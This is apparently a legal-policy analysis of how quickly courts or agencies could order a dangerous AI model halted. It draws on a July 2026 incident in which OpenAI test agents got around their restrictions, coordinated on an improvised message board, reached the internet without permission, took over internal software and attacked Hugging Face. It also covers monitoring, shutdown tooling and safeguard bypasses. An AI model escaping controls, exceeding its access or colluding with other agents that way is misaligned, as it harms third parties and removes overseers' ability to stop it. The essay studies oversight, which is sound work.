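An agency can usually order a halt sooner than a judge can because it does not need outside approval. But deciding to order a halt takes up only part of the time between the first sign of danger and the system stopping.

### Five parts of the delay

Officials first have to gather evidence. Somebody in the government must then approve the lawsuit or the order, and a judge or the head of the agency makes the decision. After that, officials serve the order on the company, which carries it out.

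The table gives rough hours for each part in an emergency with good preparation. The hours are assumed rather than measured, for a case in which the company cooperates and Congress has passed a law for AI like section 303 of the Clean Air Act, so officials can take either route based on the danger alone.

| Part | TRO | Summary order | What the route changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | 6 hours | 6 hours | A judge wants sworn statements; an agency needs a file that will survive a later challenge |
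| Internal approval | 4 hours | 2 hours | The Justice Department usually has to agree to a lawsuit |
| Decision | 24 hours | 2 hours | Lawyers must write court papers and find a judge, who may want to hear the company |
| Service | 1 hour | 1 hour | Very little, since an email may be enough for either |
| Compliance | 1 hour | 1 hour | Very little if the company is willing |
| Total | 36 hours | 12 hours | |

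The agency route is a day faster here, almost entirely because the decision takes less time, but that matters little if gathering the evidence takes weeks.

### How quickly judges rule

The 24-hour figure for a judge's decision matches what an OSHA official told GAO about workplace injunctions. Nobody seems to regularly publish figures on how long federal judges take to rule on agencies' emergency requests, so the other evidence comes from individual cases.

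Judges can rule outside office hours. Rule 77 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats every district court as always open for filing papers and issuing orders, and many courts keep a judge on duty for emergencies.

Courts acted within a day in June 1971, when the Justice Department tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. On Tuesday, June 15, it asked a judge in New York to stop the *New York Times*, and he issued a temporary restraining order the same day. That Friday it asked a judge in Washington to stop the *Washington Post*. He refused that evening, but an appeals court reversed him early on Saturday morning. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers on June 30, 15 days after the government's first request.

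In March 1979, the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article about how hydrogen bombs work. A federal judge in Milwaukee granted a temporary restraining order (TRO) within about a day and a preliminary injunction 17 days later. The SEC waited two days for its TRO in the DEBT Box case. Private parties can get TROs just as quickly. On Saturday, March 15, 2025, a judge in Washington issued a TRO blocking the deportation of five Venezuelan men within hours of their lawsuit, and a broader one that evening.

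These cases probably make courts look faster than they usually are, because people remember them partly for how quickly the judges acted. A judge can also quickly refuse a request, as xAI found in Minnesota. Judges take much longer to decide on preliminary injunctions, and EPA did not obtain one against Denka in two years.

### When OpenAI and the government knew

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much time can pass before either route is available. OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions for weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission.

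On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of some internal software. OpenAI rebuilt the software and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8. They got their first secrets out of Hugging Face's systems at 4:38 a.m. on July 11. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent researchers to OpenAI's offices to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their activity peaked on July 11, and many of their runs ended early the next day, for reasons METR did not know.

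Hugging Face stopped the attack itself. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company did so two days after detecting the attack. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's reconstruction, which ends at 2:14 p.m. on July 13.

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement but did not know which AI model was responsible. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the attack with OpenAI's own tests. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

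OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 p.m. on Sunday, July 19, this time about agents inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m. They found the link to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI announced it on July 21.

The date the federal government found out is less clear. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported on July 23 that White House adviser Michael Kratsios had received a briefing, but did not say when. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking OpenAI for a briefing.

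On August 4, two weeks after the public announcement, state attorneys general sent OpenAI a joint letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The letter was not an order, but it demanded that OpenAI immediately stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

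OpenAI is the only source for the dates on which its staff learned things. METR agreed to leave OpenAI's own investigation out of its study and did not check OpenAI's report before publication.

### Where each order would have fallen

The table below applies the 12-hour and 36-hour totals to three moments in July. It assumes that somebody told a federal official immediately and that the official already knew OpenAI was involved, which was not true at any of these times.

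| Officials learn of the danger (UTC) | Summary order stops the agents | TRO stops the agents |
|---|---|---|
| July 5, 7:50 p.m.: OpenAI opens a security investigation | July 6, 7:50 a.m. | July 7, 7:50 a.m. |
| July 11, 4:38 a.m.: agents get the first secrets from Hugging Face | July 11, 4:38 p.m. | July 12, 4:38 p.m. |
| July 19, 12:03 p.m.: OpenAI receives the later alert | July 20, 12:03 a.m. | July 21, 12:03 a.m. |

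With a warning on July 5, either order could have prevented the attack. Even the TRO would have taken effect 16 hours before the agents got back onto the internet. The hard part would have been persuading a judge or agency head to issue an order. No outside company had reported any harm, and OpenAI would have said that it had found the problem and was fixing it. A judge applying *Winter* might well have refused. An agency head could have signed an order on weaker evidence, but would have had to overrule the company's engineers about their own systems.

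An official who heard about the June 27 alert would have had an even weaker case, because OpenAI's own staff saw no need to stop. A temporary restraining order granted without notice after that alert would have expired around July 12, in the middle of the attack, unless the judge extended it.

The choice of route would have mattered most on July 11. A summary order that afternoon would have stopped the agents when they were most active, although some had already begun running commands on Hugging Face's machines. By the time the TRO took effect a day later, many of the agents had stopped and the others had taken many more passwords and keys. The TRO could still have prevented some harm, because the agents did not copy Hugging Face's private source code until early on July 13.

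The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the July 19 alert, so neither order would have helped the company. OpenAI began stopping the tests on its own more than six hours before even the summary order would have taken effect. An order could still have stopped OpenAI from restarting the tests or made it shut down related work sooner. OpenAI kept training and running the research model behind most of the attack until July 25.

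### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop models running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output stops within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. The 12-hour summary order takes more than 1,200 times as long, so almost all the delay in halting a model today would come from people deciding what to do.

But the 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice the problem and decide to act. On July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours to get from the alert to the first shutdowns, and agents broke further into its systems during that time. Finding every running copy took longer. By July 23, staff had reported all work with that family of research models shut down, but on July 29 they found and stopped another version. The 35-second figure is also for research computers, and a service with millions of customers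 may take longer to withdraw. In June, Anthropic needed almost five hours after receiving the Commerce Department's letter.

OpenAI also changed its rules on when to pause work. Its monitoring system should now notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff should pause the work if they cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Under that rule, the staff on call on June 27 would have had to pause the test, because they knew the activity was real.

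According to OpenAI, its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A company that stopped a test after such an alert could act before an official had finished gathering evidence. A law requiring companies to do this might therefore save more time than replacing a temporary restraining order with a summary agency order. The law would still depend on the company to notice the danger and respond to the alert, so the government would also need its own power to stop the test if the company failed to.

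### When the agency loses its lead

The court route is sometimes faster. EPA signed the Limetree order about 45 hours after the fire, nine hours longer than the table allows for the entire court route. The judge in the *New York Times* case needed less than a day. An agency loses its speed advantage if only one senior official can sign and that person is hard to reach, or if the statute requires the agency to consult other bodies first.

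An immediate agency order can lose its speed advantage if the company refuses to obey. Suppose the order reaches the developer after 11 hours, and the model is still running an hour later. The government then has to ask a judge to enforce the order. If the judge takes 24 hours, and service and compliance take another two, the model stops after 38 hours. That is two hours later than if the government had gone to court at the start, and it doesn't include time for the Justice Department to approve the lawsuit.

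Preparing the court papers in advance would shorten this, and the company's open refusal might make the judge decide faster. A company can also defy a temporary restraining order (TRO), but its case would already be before a judge who could hold it in contempt.

A judge could also stay the agency's order. If the company asked for a stay as soon as it switched off the model, and a judge granted it 24 hours later, the model could be running again at hour 36, just when a TRO would have stopped it. The order would still have stopped the model for a day, and a judge willing to grant the stay would probably have refused the TRO. But a one-day halt is little use against a danger that lasts for weeks. A TRO takes effect later, but a judge has already approved it, and the company usually cannot appeal it.

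### When officials learn too late

In the Hugging Face case, officials lost far more time waiting for information than they could have saved by choosing the faster route. Law enforcement knew about the attack by July 16 but did not know who was behind it, and an agency cannot serve an order on a company it has not identified.

One advantage of going to court is that judges sometimes issue orders against unnamed defendants. In February 2010, Microsoft persuaded a federal judge in Virginia to have 277 internet domains cut off from a network of infected computers before anyone had identified the network's operators. Hugging Face's attackers used public web services to direct their work, so a judge could perhaps have ordered those services to close the accounts. An agency with power only over AI developers could not have done that.

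Reporting laws could give officials an earlier warning, but the current ones probably did not cover this incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met all these conditions. A California emergency official told state lawmakers in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

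Even a broader definition would have needed a short deadline. California gives developers 15 days to report. If that period had started when OpenAI opened its investigation on July 5, it would have ended on July 20, a week after the attack was over. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have ended on July 8, almost 57 hours before the agents got their first secrets from Hugging Face. That would have left enough time for a summary order or a TRO, if the report had contained enough evidence to justify one.

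The evidence might still have been missing. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's and California's laws require little more than a date and a short description, and California says OpenAI provided little even in response to the state's later subpoena.

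## Who is better placed to judge whether an AI system is dangerous?

An agency may employ people who test AI models professionally, while few federal judges have that background. But the official who signs an agency's order often has no more engineering training than a judge, so both have to rely on specialists.

### Four questions before midnight

In the Friday case, the decision-maker has six hours to answer four questions, and different people hold the information for each.

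| Question | What would help to answer it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do the dangerous thing? | A repeatable test, with results from weaker models for comparison | The laboratory, the developer, and any agency that tested the model earlier |
| Has somebody got past the safeguards? | The exact wording, and access to the version on sale | The laboratory and the developer |
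| How likely is serious harm, and how soon? | Signs of planned attacks, and knowledge of hospitals' defenses | Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, and hospitals |
| Would something narrower than a shutdown work? | Details of the safeguards and of who uses the model | The developer |

Tests of what a model can do are easy to misread, so a single alarming result reported by phone proves little. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software testers build around it, so testers must try several setups to learn what it can do. They may then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or just tried everything until something worked.

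A broken safeguard is easier to confirm, because anyone with an account can test it in minutes if the laboratory supplies the exact prompt. It takes longer to work out how much the prompt unlocks, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about that in June.

No test of the model can answer the third question. The laboratory may show that the model writes working attack code, but whether criminals will use it on a hospital this weekend depends on who has seen the wording and how well hospitals protect themselves. The developer knows most about the fourth question, but it has the strongest reason to say that a small fix is enough.

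### The government's testing center

The usual argument for leaving these questions to an agency is that it has permanent specialist staff and already holds test results when an emergency begins. It also deals with the same companies repeatedly, so it learns whose claims to trust. The closest US equivalent is CAISI, the Commerce Department center that found Anthropic's first repairs inadequate in June. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

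The center has experience and access that help it judge whether a model is dangerous. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That month it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff can learn in advance what a model could do if someone got past them.

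But the center is very small, with a staff that Rasser put at roughly 30 in July. It had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, which IFP breaks down into a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. IFP estimated that the center would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

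The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, partly for rapid testing of frontier models. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 34 new positions for AI work, enough to roughly double the center's staff if all of them went there. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed raising the center's funding to $100 million, but FedScoop reports that he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what it would need. More money would take time to have an effect. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that a government cannot realistically build this kind of expertise in days or even months.

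The center also depends on the companies' goodwill, because its testing agreements are voluntary. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that Meta had not signed one by June 24. A developer that expected a halt might stop sharing its models.

Repeated dealings help less when the people involved keep changing. The White House removed one head of the center in April after four days, and the next resigned in July after three months, according to Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Outside experts therefore have less chance to find mistakes in its methods before an emergency order relies on them.

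Even good testers may have little influence on the decision. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but that its evaluations made little difference. A law could require the official who signs a halt order to attach the testers' written findings. The official could still disagree with the testers, but a judge could later see where they differed.

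### What judges are good at

Judges regularly deal with experts who disagree. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that expert testimony is reliable before admitting it. Judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the expert's theory or method, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether other specialists have reviewed it. These questions are also useful for evaluating a test of an AI model, but an official in a hurry may not ask them.

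A judge also has no AI program to protect. CAISI tests models for national security risks, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also gives it the jobs of serving as the industry's main contact in government and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Officials in that position might be too lenient with a company the administration likes or too harsh on one it dislikes. A judge can question the center's testers without worrying about losing access to the next model.

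Judges may not understand the answers they get. In 2001, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues reported on a survey of 400 American state judges, in which only about one in twenty clearly understood how an error rate bears on scientific evidence. The survey is old and did not cover federal judges, but AI testing is hardly easier to follow. A judge also cannot rerun the test, and in an ex parte hearing, where the other side is absent, may hear a false claim that goes uncorrected, as happened in the DEBT Box case.

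Federal courts usually assign cases at random, so the judge who hears an AI case may never have handled one before. Congress partly addressed this problem for patent cases in 2011 with a ten-year program that let judges in certain courts pass them to colleagues who had volunteered to hear them. A similar program for AI emergencies would cost little, although there might be too few cases for the volunteers to gain much experience.

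### Can a court get its own expert within a day?

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert witness who works for neither side. The expert must agree to serve, tell both sides what they found, and answer either side's questions under oath. Judges rarely use this power, even when they have months to decide. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, about four in five judges had never appointed such an expert. The process could work within a day only if both sides quickly accepted the same person and the developer gave that person immediate access to the model.

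A technical adviser is quicker to use, because the adviser only explains things to the judge and does not give evidence. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's use of an economist to help calculate an injured child's damages. In the Friday case, an adviser could explain how a classifier works, or why ten attempts are too few to show how often an attack succeeds, but could not supply the missing test results. If the judge and the adviser talk in private, the company's lawyers cannot correct the adviser's mistakes.

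A special master takes over part of a judge's work, such as sorting documents or proposing findings. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge must let the parties comment before appointing one, and the candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. In August 2022, Donald Trump asked for a special master to review documents that the FBI had taken from his Florida home. The judge appointed one 24 days later.

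A judge can also delegate too much to a special master. In December 1997, the judge in a Justice Department case against Microsoft over bundling its web browser with Windows asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig to propose findings on the dispute. An appeals court suspended Lessig's work within two months and later canceled the appointment, because the judge had handed the central issues to someone who was not a judge. In an AI case, a special master would be more useful after the halt, for example to check whether the developer had met the conditions for restarting.

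The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, can get outside advice faster. Under a 2015 law, its presiding judges keep a list of at least five outsiders whom the court can call on for legal or technical advice, all of whom must be eligible for security clearances. Congress could create a similar list for AI emergencies, have the experts checked for conflicts of interest in advance, and require developers to give them access to their models. A judge might then have independent advice within a few hours.

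### How far judges trust an agency's forecast

Judges who review an agency's order are especially reluctant to second-guess its scientific forecasts. The Supreme Court gave agencies wide discretion in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment once it was buried and sealed. Nobody had yet built a permanent site for this waste, and the Commission admitted that the assumption was uncertain.

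An appeals court rejected the assumption, but the Supreme Court upheld it 8–0. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

A forecast of what people will do with a new AI model fits that description well. But the Commission had gathered evidence over several years, disclosed the uncertainty, and balanced its optimistic assumption with pessimistic ones in the same calculation. Its decision also did not immediately shut down any business. An AI agency that wrote its order in an afternoon would have much less evidence and analysis to present to a judge.

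Eighteen days later, the Supreme Court showed the limits of this deference in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. Car safety regulators had dropped a rule that required either airbags or automatic seat belts. They doubted the automatic belts would do much good, but never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that their decision was arbitrary. An official who shuts down a whole model without considering whether to suspend only some accounts would risk the same ruling.

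An agency also cannot defend its order later by giving the judge a better reason. If a court had reviewed the June order this way, it would have had little to defer to unless Commerce had already recorded its reasons in an internal file.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a different kind of deference. Since the 1984 *Chevron* case, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges now decide for themselves what a law means, though they may still find an agency's reading persuasive.

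The decision did not change how judges review an agency's findings of fact or policy choices. Congress can still leave a matter to an agency's discretion, within limits that courts enforce. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute over a railway in Utah, the Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about which environmental effects to study and in how much detail.

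After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide whether using a hosted AI model is an export without being bound by Commerce's reading of the law. The judge would give much more weight to an agency's factual finding, such as that the model can break into a hospital's network. Some disputes would involve both legal and factual questions. For example, a judge would have to interpret the word "imminent" in a statute, but whether a particular model poses an imminent danger would depend mostly on the facts.

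After *Starbucks*, an agency gets much less of this deference when it asks a court for an injunction. CAISI's testers would have to sign sworn statements and persuade the judge. If the agency issued its own order, the same testers would probably write the findings that a judge later reviewed. The government needs their expertise either way, but the route affects who questions them and whether that happens before or after the model is shut down.

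### Can an agency check a claim in 72 hours?

Rasser proposes a three-day government review for acute threats. Developers spend months testing their own models, but Rasser argues that a review this short could work because the reviewers would check one specific claim against results they already held from testing the model before release. The agency could then issue a temporary order, and it would have 30 days to write a full decision.

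This answer is persuasive for a claim like the one in the Friday case. The reviewers could try the laboratory's wording on the version on sale, then compare the replies with what the model did in earlier tests without its safeguards. If the model had been bad at hacking even without them, the laboratory's wording would be less alarming.

Recent experience also suggests that testers can work at close to this speed. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026. The British institute and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, according to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026). Assessing a new model's hacking abilities in general is a bigger job than checking one claim, and they finished it within a week of the release.

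The proposal works less well without relevant results from earlier tests. Testing a single model before release would probably have revealed little about the danger at OpenAI in July, when hundreds of agents worked together inside a flawed test environment. Developers also change their models and safeguards after release, which makes old results less useful. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

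Outside auditors could eventually supply more results. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have each promised to hire one by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). But the promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

A quick review is also better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. If the laboratory's wording fails when the reviewers try it, a slightly different version may still work. The reviewers would also have to estimate how likely an attack was and whether a narrower fix would be enough, and earlier test results are little help with either. A staff of about 30 might manage one such review over a weekend but struggle with two.

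The bigger problem is that Rasser's proposal puts the temporary order after the review. The model in the Friday case could stay on until Monday evening, about twice as long as a well-prepared government might need to get a TRO. The agency could instead halt the model first and let the order lapse after 72 hours unless the reviewers confirmed the claim. The developer could lose up to three days of sales to a false alarm, but nobody could use the model to attack a hospital during the review.

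## Which route has the stronger claim to legitimacy?

The court route has the stronger claim to legitimacy, mainly because a judge outside the executive branch decides before the model is shut down. But much of the agency route's disadvantage comes from how Congress writes the law. A judge who hears only the government also offers less protection than one who hears both sides.

### Four parts of legitimacy

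People who call a halt legitimate may mean that the legislature authorized it, that a neutral person decided on it, that the government publicly explained it, or that the company can get a mistake corrected. A halt can meet some of these standards without meeting the others. In June, for example, the Commerce Department cited statutory authority for its order but gave the public no detailed reasons.

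The table shows scores from 0 to 5 for a TRO and two kinds of summary order. The scores are rough judgments for cases where the company gets to speak before the judge rules.

| | TRO | Summary order under a broad, vague power | Summary order under a law like the Mine Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority from the legislature | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Neutral decision-maker | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Public reasons | 4 | 1 | 4 |
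| Remedy for mistakes | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If Congress passes a law on dangerous AI models, a judge and an agency can both rely on it. The two routes differ more when the law is unclear. A judge considers whether the law covers the case before ordering a halt, whereas an agency decides that for itself, as Commerce did when it treated the use of a hosted model as an export. The company can challenge the agency's reading later, perhaps by citing the major questions doctrine, but its model stays off in the meantime.

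Federal judges keep their jobs for life and gain nothing from a halt, whereas an agency head may have been arguing with the company for weeks. A law like the Mine Act scores slightly better for neutrality than a vague power because an independent commission hears the dispute, though only after the order takes effect. If the judge hears only the government, the court's neutrality score should fall to about 3, because even an impartial judge can be misled.

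Rule 65 requires a judge to explain an injunction, and the Mine Act requires an inspector to describe the danger in detail. An agency's order can therefore get the same score for public reasons as a court's if a statute requires the agency to explain it. Neither gets a 5, because officials may keep some of the evidence secret.

A temporary restraining order soon expires, and the company can quickly ask the judge to lift it, whereas an agency's order may last until the agency withdraws it. Either way, a company that wins its case will probably never recover its lost sales, because the federal government posts no security for an injunction and the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow claims for damages. Congress could let developers claim compensation for a baseless halt, but officials who feared the cost might then hesitate in a real emergency.

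### When should an agency act first?

In his 1972 article "Summary Action by Administrative Agencies", James Freedman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, treated agency action before a hearing as an exception that the government has to justify. The usual justification is that waiting would endanger an important public interest, such as public health or the soundness of banks. In his 1978 book *Crisis and Legitimacy*, Freedman argued that fair procedures are one reason people accept agencies' power.

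For AI, this means officials who want to skip the hearing should have to explain what could go wrong during the hours or days it would take. It is not enough that the model is powerful or might be dangerous next year.

The Supreme Court gave judges a more exact test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped paying George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him an oral hearing. The Court weighed three things:

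- how much the decision affects the person's interests
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of that safeguard

Eldridge lost. The Court thought specialists' medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for the decision. He could also reply in writing before the payments stopped, and would have received back payments if he had won a later hearing.

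A developer has a stronger argument for being heard first than someone whose disability payments are about to be stopped, because tests of new AI models are easier to misread than medical evidence and nobody will repay the developer's lost sales. But the government also has a stronger argument for acting quickly against a dangerous model, since a delay in stopping disability payments costs only money.

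If the agency in the Friday case could spend two hours on a call with the company before deciding, the *Mathews* test would probably favor making the call. If the model earns $10 million a day and a mistaken halt would last three days, a mistake costs the company $30 million. A call that cut the chance of a mistake by ten percentage points would save it $3 million on average. The laboratory put the chance of deaths within a month at one in twenty, which is about 1 in 7,200 for any two hours if the risk is spread evenly. The risk might be several times higher on the first night, because people are already sharing the wording, but it would still be small. *Mathews* does not require a judge to do this arithmetic.

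The answer changes if a warning might lead the company to publish the model's weights, or if the harm has already begun. On July 11, for example, a two-hour discussion would have let OpenAI's agents keep taking passwords from Hugging Face for another two hours.

### How the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk

Officials can also use an emergency power to punish a company they dislike. The Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic is the best recent example of officials using a security power against an AI company during a dispute with it. The designation did not halt a model, though, since most customers could keep using Claude.

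The military had been using special versions of Claude since March 2025. Claude's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said he would designate it a supply chain risk if it refused. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), he also said he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

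Anthropic refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, "effective immediately".

Anthropic received the formal designation as a supply chain risk afterward, on March 4, in two letters that each cited a different law. The letter under the older law gave it 30 days to appeal but did not explain the factual basis for the decision. That explanation was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The company first saw the memorandum when the government filed it in court.

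### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that challenges under the newer law, from 2018, can go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the designation under the older law in San Francisco, along with the President's and Hegseth's posts.

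Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction there on March 26. She accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, but found that the government had gone much further and was probably punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Michael had complained in his own memorandum of the company's "hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the law applied to adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and that Anthropic had not become one by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had not explained why a milder measure would fail. When she asked about Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, the government's lawyer agreed that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and said he did not know why Hegseth had announced it.

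The government appealed on April 2, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief to the D.C. Circuit. Lin gave her final judgment on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which applied *Mathews* to the Pentagon's decision. Michael had feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence otherwise. Lin concluded that Anthropic could have corrected this misunderstanding if the Pentagon had asked.

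She agreed that a real emergency can justify acting first, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money, but found no such emergency here. The Pentagon should therefore have told Anthropic what it was planning, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, all of which an agency could do by email, even outside business hours.

In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) reached the opposite result on the other designation, refusing to suspend it during the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They gave more weight to the problem of judges managing the military's AI suppliers during an active conflict.

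On September 25, the same court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without a bad motive, and noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with deception and subversion, and that a company openly enforcing its contract was doing neither.

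For an AI halt, the most important part of the decision is how the majority treated the missing warning. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had received the supporting material on March 19 and responded to it, and Hegseth had rejected its objections on June 3. By this reasoning, an agency could halt a model without warning, reject the company's objections a few months later, and then argue that a warning would have made no difference. The official who judges the objections may be the same one who signed the order. A developer could answer that a warning might have persuaded the agency to choose a narrower halt, before customers started to leave.

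Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned decisions favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

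### Did the courts act soon enough?

| Date in 2026 | Days since the posts | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the bans |
| March 26 | 27 | Lin blocks the bans and one designation |
| April 8 | 40 | The D.C. Circuit leaves the other designation in force |
| August 27 | 181 | Lin rules for Anthropic in her final judgment |
| September 25 | 210 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation |

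For Anthropic's civilian business, the injunction probably came soon enough. The company said that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled within days of the posts, and that more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Lin's order removed the broadest threats in under a month. Chambers, a legal publisher, notes that she delayed its effect by seven days so that the government could seek an emergency appeal. The government later cited Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the label had not harmed the company. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the bans.

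The courts did not protect Anthropic's military business. The designation still in force has kept the company out of Pentagon work for nine months, and winning the case now would not bring back the lost contracts.

A developer whose model is halted would need a faster ruling. Lin issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had sued over the June export order on June 15, the same pace would have produced a ruling on July 2, one day after Fable 5 returned worldwide. A seven-day delay like the one in March would have moved that to July 9. Anthropic had asked Lin for a TRO in March, which could have been quicker, but she wanted a fuller record and more time for the government to respond. Another judge might well want the same when officials cite national security. A law on AI halts would therefore need to set a deadline of a few days for the first independent review, as aviation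 law does for emergency orders.

Lin's ruling also depended heavily on what officials had said in public. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of arrogance and betrayal. An official who wanted to punish a developer could instead cite a worrying test result and avoid public attacks, which would make retaliation very hard to prove. The court route helps because the government has to prove the danger before the halt, whatever its motives.

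### Support for a power to block, with limits

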